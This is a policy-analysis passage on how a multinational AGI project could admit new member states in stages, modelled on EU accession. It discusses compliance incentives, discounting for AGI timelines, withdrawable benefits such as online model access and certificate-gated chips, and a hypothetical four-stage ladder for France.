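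The limit would have to change as methods improved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and discusses leaving the conditions for relaxing restrictions to a later stage, because AI develops quickly, whereas the ozone layer was depleted slowly. Deferring them is sensible for safety, but EU candidates have complained about conditions that arrive late. Founders could reduce this problem by fixing in advance who may change the limit and how much notice applicants get.

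Most governments would give up almost nothing by promising not to train the largest models, because they could not train them anyway. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equivalent to about 1,079,000 advanced chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. The condition would therefore constrain mainly China and a handful of middle powers, whereas every EU candidate had to rewrite thousands of laws.

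MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, but his draft does not require later entrants to be democratic. The EU record supports omitting this requirement if the aim is to stop a race, since governments refused political reforms more than any others. But an authoritarian government could then buy votes in the project.

Some applicants would have alternatives to joining. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build advanced AI together without the United States or China, in a partnership that includes founding members and research partners. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let foreigners, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. His plan could still include a kind of membership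 condition, because he suggests reserving the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

### A reward that may come too late

RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes the emergence of AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Some forecasts from 2026 put decisive AI capability a few years away. On either timeline, a country that began an EU-style accession process today might still be negotiating when others built AGI.

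The compliance inequality can include this risk. Let h be the yearly chance that the outcome is settled before the applicant gets in, for instance because one country has built AGI and taken control of it. If a seat is then worth nothing, a government complies only if

p × (d × (1 − h))^t × R > C

With d = 0.9 and h = 0.3, the reward shrinks by 37% for each year of waiting instead of 10%. The table uses the same reward of 100 and cost of 30 as before.

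| Wait for entry | Value today without the risk | Value with the risk | Chance of admission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 | 63 | Above 0.48 |
| 2 years | 81 | 40 | Above 0.76 |
| 4 years | 66 | 16 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10 years | 35 | 1 | Even certainty is not enough |

A completely trustworthy promise would be worth accepting only if entry came within about two years and seven months. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 30% a year. At 10%, a seat four years away would still be worth 43. Fear of exclusion could also make a seat more valuable. If a seat were worth 200, a four-year wait would be just about acceptable even at 30%.

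Governments can set up a joint project faster than the EU admits members. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar find that Intelsat's founders signed an agreement two years after the American law of August 1962 that authorised talks. The founders did this by keeping the group small and leaving the hardest questions to a later treaty. The European countries also negotiated as a bloc, which saved time and gave them more bargaining power.

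Admitting countries can be faster still when a club requires little of its members. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 and had 25 signatories to its declaration by August, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. Its rewards are modest too. Signatories get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that a smaller group of ten countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology in November. Governments will evidently join AI clubs within months, but this is little evidence of how fast they would open their data centres to inspectors.

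Founders could also reduce the risk of waiting by promising benefits to applicants who have not yet joined when AGI arrives. Suppose these benefits would be worth 40 to an applicant. Over a four-year wait, the promise adds nearly 25 to the 16 in the table, for a total of about 40. The applicant would comply if it thought the chance of the founders keeping both promises was above about 0.74. Forethought's benefits for countries in good standing could be used for this promise. But the founders would have to provide them when they least needed anyone else.

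### Benefits that founders cannot take back

The EU can freeze a government's funds, but a project that gave a country its model weights could not take them back.

Belfield considers two ways to share a trained model. Users in member countries could reach it over the internet while the weights stayed in one place. Or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country and monitor them, much as inspectors monitor power stations that receive enriched uranium. However, inspectors can detect diverted uranium by measuring how much is missing, and that check would not detect copied weights because the originals stay in place.

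Internet access is much easier to control. In June 2026 the American government ordered an export block on Anthropic's Mythos model because of national security fears, according to Egypt Independent's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). Two weeks later, it let the company release the model to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. EU ministers would struggle to agree on a sanction in two weeks, let alone lift it.

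Advanced chips fall in between. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. Founders could disable such chips even after delivering them. In 2024 he expected these features to need more research before manufacturers could add them without making the chips less efficient or secure.

A rough calculation shows why the order of rewards matters. Suppose sharing weights with an applicant would bring the founders 10 units of benefit, and a betrayal would do them 500 units of harm. They should share only if they put the chance of betrayal below 2%. If giving the applicant online access would bring them 5 units of benefit, and misuse would do 20 units of harm before they cut off access, they can accept a risk of up to 25%. Founders who know little about an applicant can therefore offer online access early and learn from how the applicant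 behaves.

Full members might never need a copy of the model's weights. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that nobody can unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agree. A new member could also receive part of the key, which would give it some control over the model without possessing it. Forethought concedes that this may not be technically feasible. The computers that run the model would also still need protection.

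### Would the founders still want new members after AGI?

Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Belfield notes that the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb afterwards. Founders of an AGI project might behave the same way. Before AGI exists, they would want other countries' money, researchers, chips and restraint. Once it exists, AI could do much of the research, and military superiority could make restraint by others unnecessary.

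The customs union similarly weakened EU members' reasons to admit Turkey, but they never gained the power to ignore it altogether.

Intelsat's founders kept their promise to renegotiate. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but under the permanent agreement of 1973 it accepted a limit of 40% and handed management of the system to Intelsat itself. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that everyone had expected America's technological lead to shrink. If its lead in AI grew instead, it might have no reason to make such a concession. They leave open whether any mechanism could enforce commitments on a member with a decisive advantage.

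Founders could try to make the promise harder to break. Forethought proposes putting half the computing capacity outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country a way to shut down the data centres. Bostrom suggests that other governments could seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke a deal. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold everything from outsiders. They would help against a government tempted to cheat, but perhaps not against one whose AI could defeat these safeguards. MacAskill also thinks the United States plausibly would not accept the shutdown switches.

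An applicant should value a benefit that arrives before AGI more than a larger one promised for afterwards. This is a stronger reason to admit countries in stages than any in the EU record, where delayed rewards were less valuable but usually still worth having.

### A four-stage ladder for France

Suppose the nine founders in MacAskill's plan start work and France applies to join. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, so it would give something up by accepting a limit on training. The accession stages below are hypothetical. The first is based on Forethought's idea of good standing, and the others on several of Belfield's technical controls.

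| Stage | What France proves | Who certifies it | What France receives | What the founders can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good standing (month 3) | It has declared its large data centres, and none is training a model above the limit | Technical inspectors who work for the project, not for any one founder | Restricted online use of the project's models, and AI-related trade | Online access within days, and trade soon after |
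| 2. Observer (month 9) | Six months of clean inspections, with every advanced chip accounted for | The same inspectors | Advanced chips with renewable certificates, a share of profits and a right to speak at meetings | Certificates, future payments and the seat |
| 3. Host (month 15) | One data centre can withstand a simulated attack by a hostile state | Security testers from several founding countries | The right to run project models there on sealed machines, and votes on ordinary decisions | The machines and the votes, but not what French staff have learned |
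| 4. Full member (month 24) | French law bans large training runs outside the project, and France still passes the earlier tests | Inspectors and testers together | Votes on major decisions and one part of the key to the weights | The votes and the key, which founders can replace, but not the knowledge |

France would move up a stage on the date of each certificate unless two thirds of the founders voted against it. The founders would still make the final decision, but no single founder could block France over an unrelated dispute, the way Greece and Bulgaria blocked North Macedonia. Independent inspectors would play roughly the role that prosecutor Carla Del Ponte played in Croatia's case.

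Splitting the reward into stages also lowers the chance of receiving it that France would need before complying. With the same 30% risk, a reward of 100 delivered all at once in month 24 would be worth about 40 to France today, while four equal parts on the dates in the table would be worth about 64. If complying cost France 30, it would need to put its chance of receiving the reward above 0.76 with the single delivery, but only above 0.47 with the four parts.

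France might decide to stop at stage 3. By month 15 the last quarter of the reward would be worth about 18, so a government that expected the ban to do it more harm than that in parliament would not continue. A candidate that stops halfway through EU accession leaves its hardest reforms undone, but France would still be respecting the training limit and admitting inspectors, which is most of what the founders wanted.

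### What the founders might object to

The founders would worry first about cheating. Mistral could rent computers in a country outside the arrangement, or use a better method to train a powerful model with fewer operations than the limit. If the founders tracked chips, the rentals would be harder to hide. To keep up with better training methods, they would have to lower the limit every year or so, and France would have to accept limits it had not seen when it applied.

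Even with only online access, France could use the models' answers to help train its own model, and the founders could not take those answers back. The project would therefore need to restrict what France could ask and how much, and would probably also have to withhold its most capable models at stage 1. That would make the first reward smaller, though it could still include models better than anything France could build alone.

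Spying is another serious objection. Belfield describes Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, as perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the atomic bomb project. To reassure the United States, Belfield would put the partnership's main computers on American soil under American security. Strict founders might also keep French researchers out of the project altogether. France would then vote on deploying systems that none of its own experts had examined closely, so its votes would be worth less.

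Founders with a lead of many years and enough money, chips and researchers would have little reason to offer France staged accession. They would have much more reason if France could join a rival project, or if they feared an outsider that was racing to catch up.

### What France might object to

France would have to stop its largest training runs at the start, and in the meantime it would get only benefits that the founders could withdraw. The quick reversal over Mythos would not reassure it, since one government decided who counted as a trusted partner. Restarting those runs would also get harder as France's researchers left and its chips aged. By month 15 the founders could demand something extra, as EU members can late in accession, and France would have much less of its own program to return to.

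The remedy is to let France withdraw its concessions too. If the founders missed a date without the two-thirds vote, France could resume training after a short notice period and keep its good standing. In the meantime, it would keep its chips and research teams. Founders may dislike this because France would remain a potential competitor, but without this right France has little protection against delay.

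A second objection is that countries might not join later for so little voting power. Under MacAskill's plan, all later entrants together could buy only 23% of the equity, and the United States could settle ordinary decisions alone. Intelsat's first agreement capped newcomers' votes at 17% and countries still joined, but a satellite network didn't threaten their independence. France, which has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, could be a founder of the project that Abecassis and colleagues propose, and it might well prefer a large share of a weaker project.

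Finally, AGI might arrive in month 12. France would then have a right to speak at meetings, chips that the founders could disable, and a promise about profits and sovereignty. If the founders broke that promise, France could resume training, but it might be too late to catch up.
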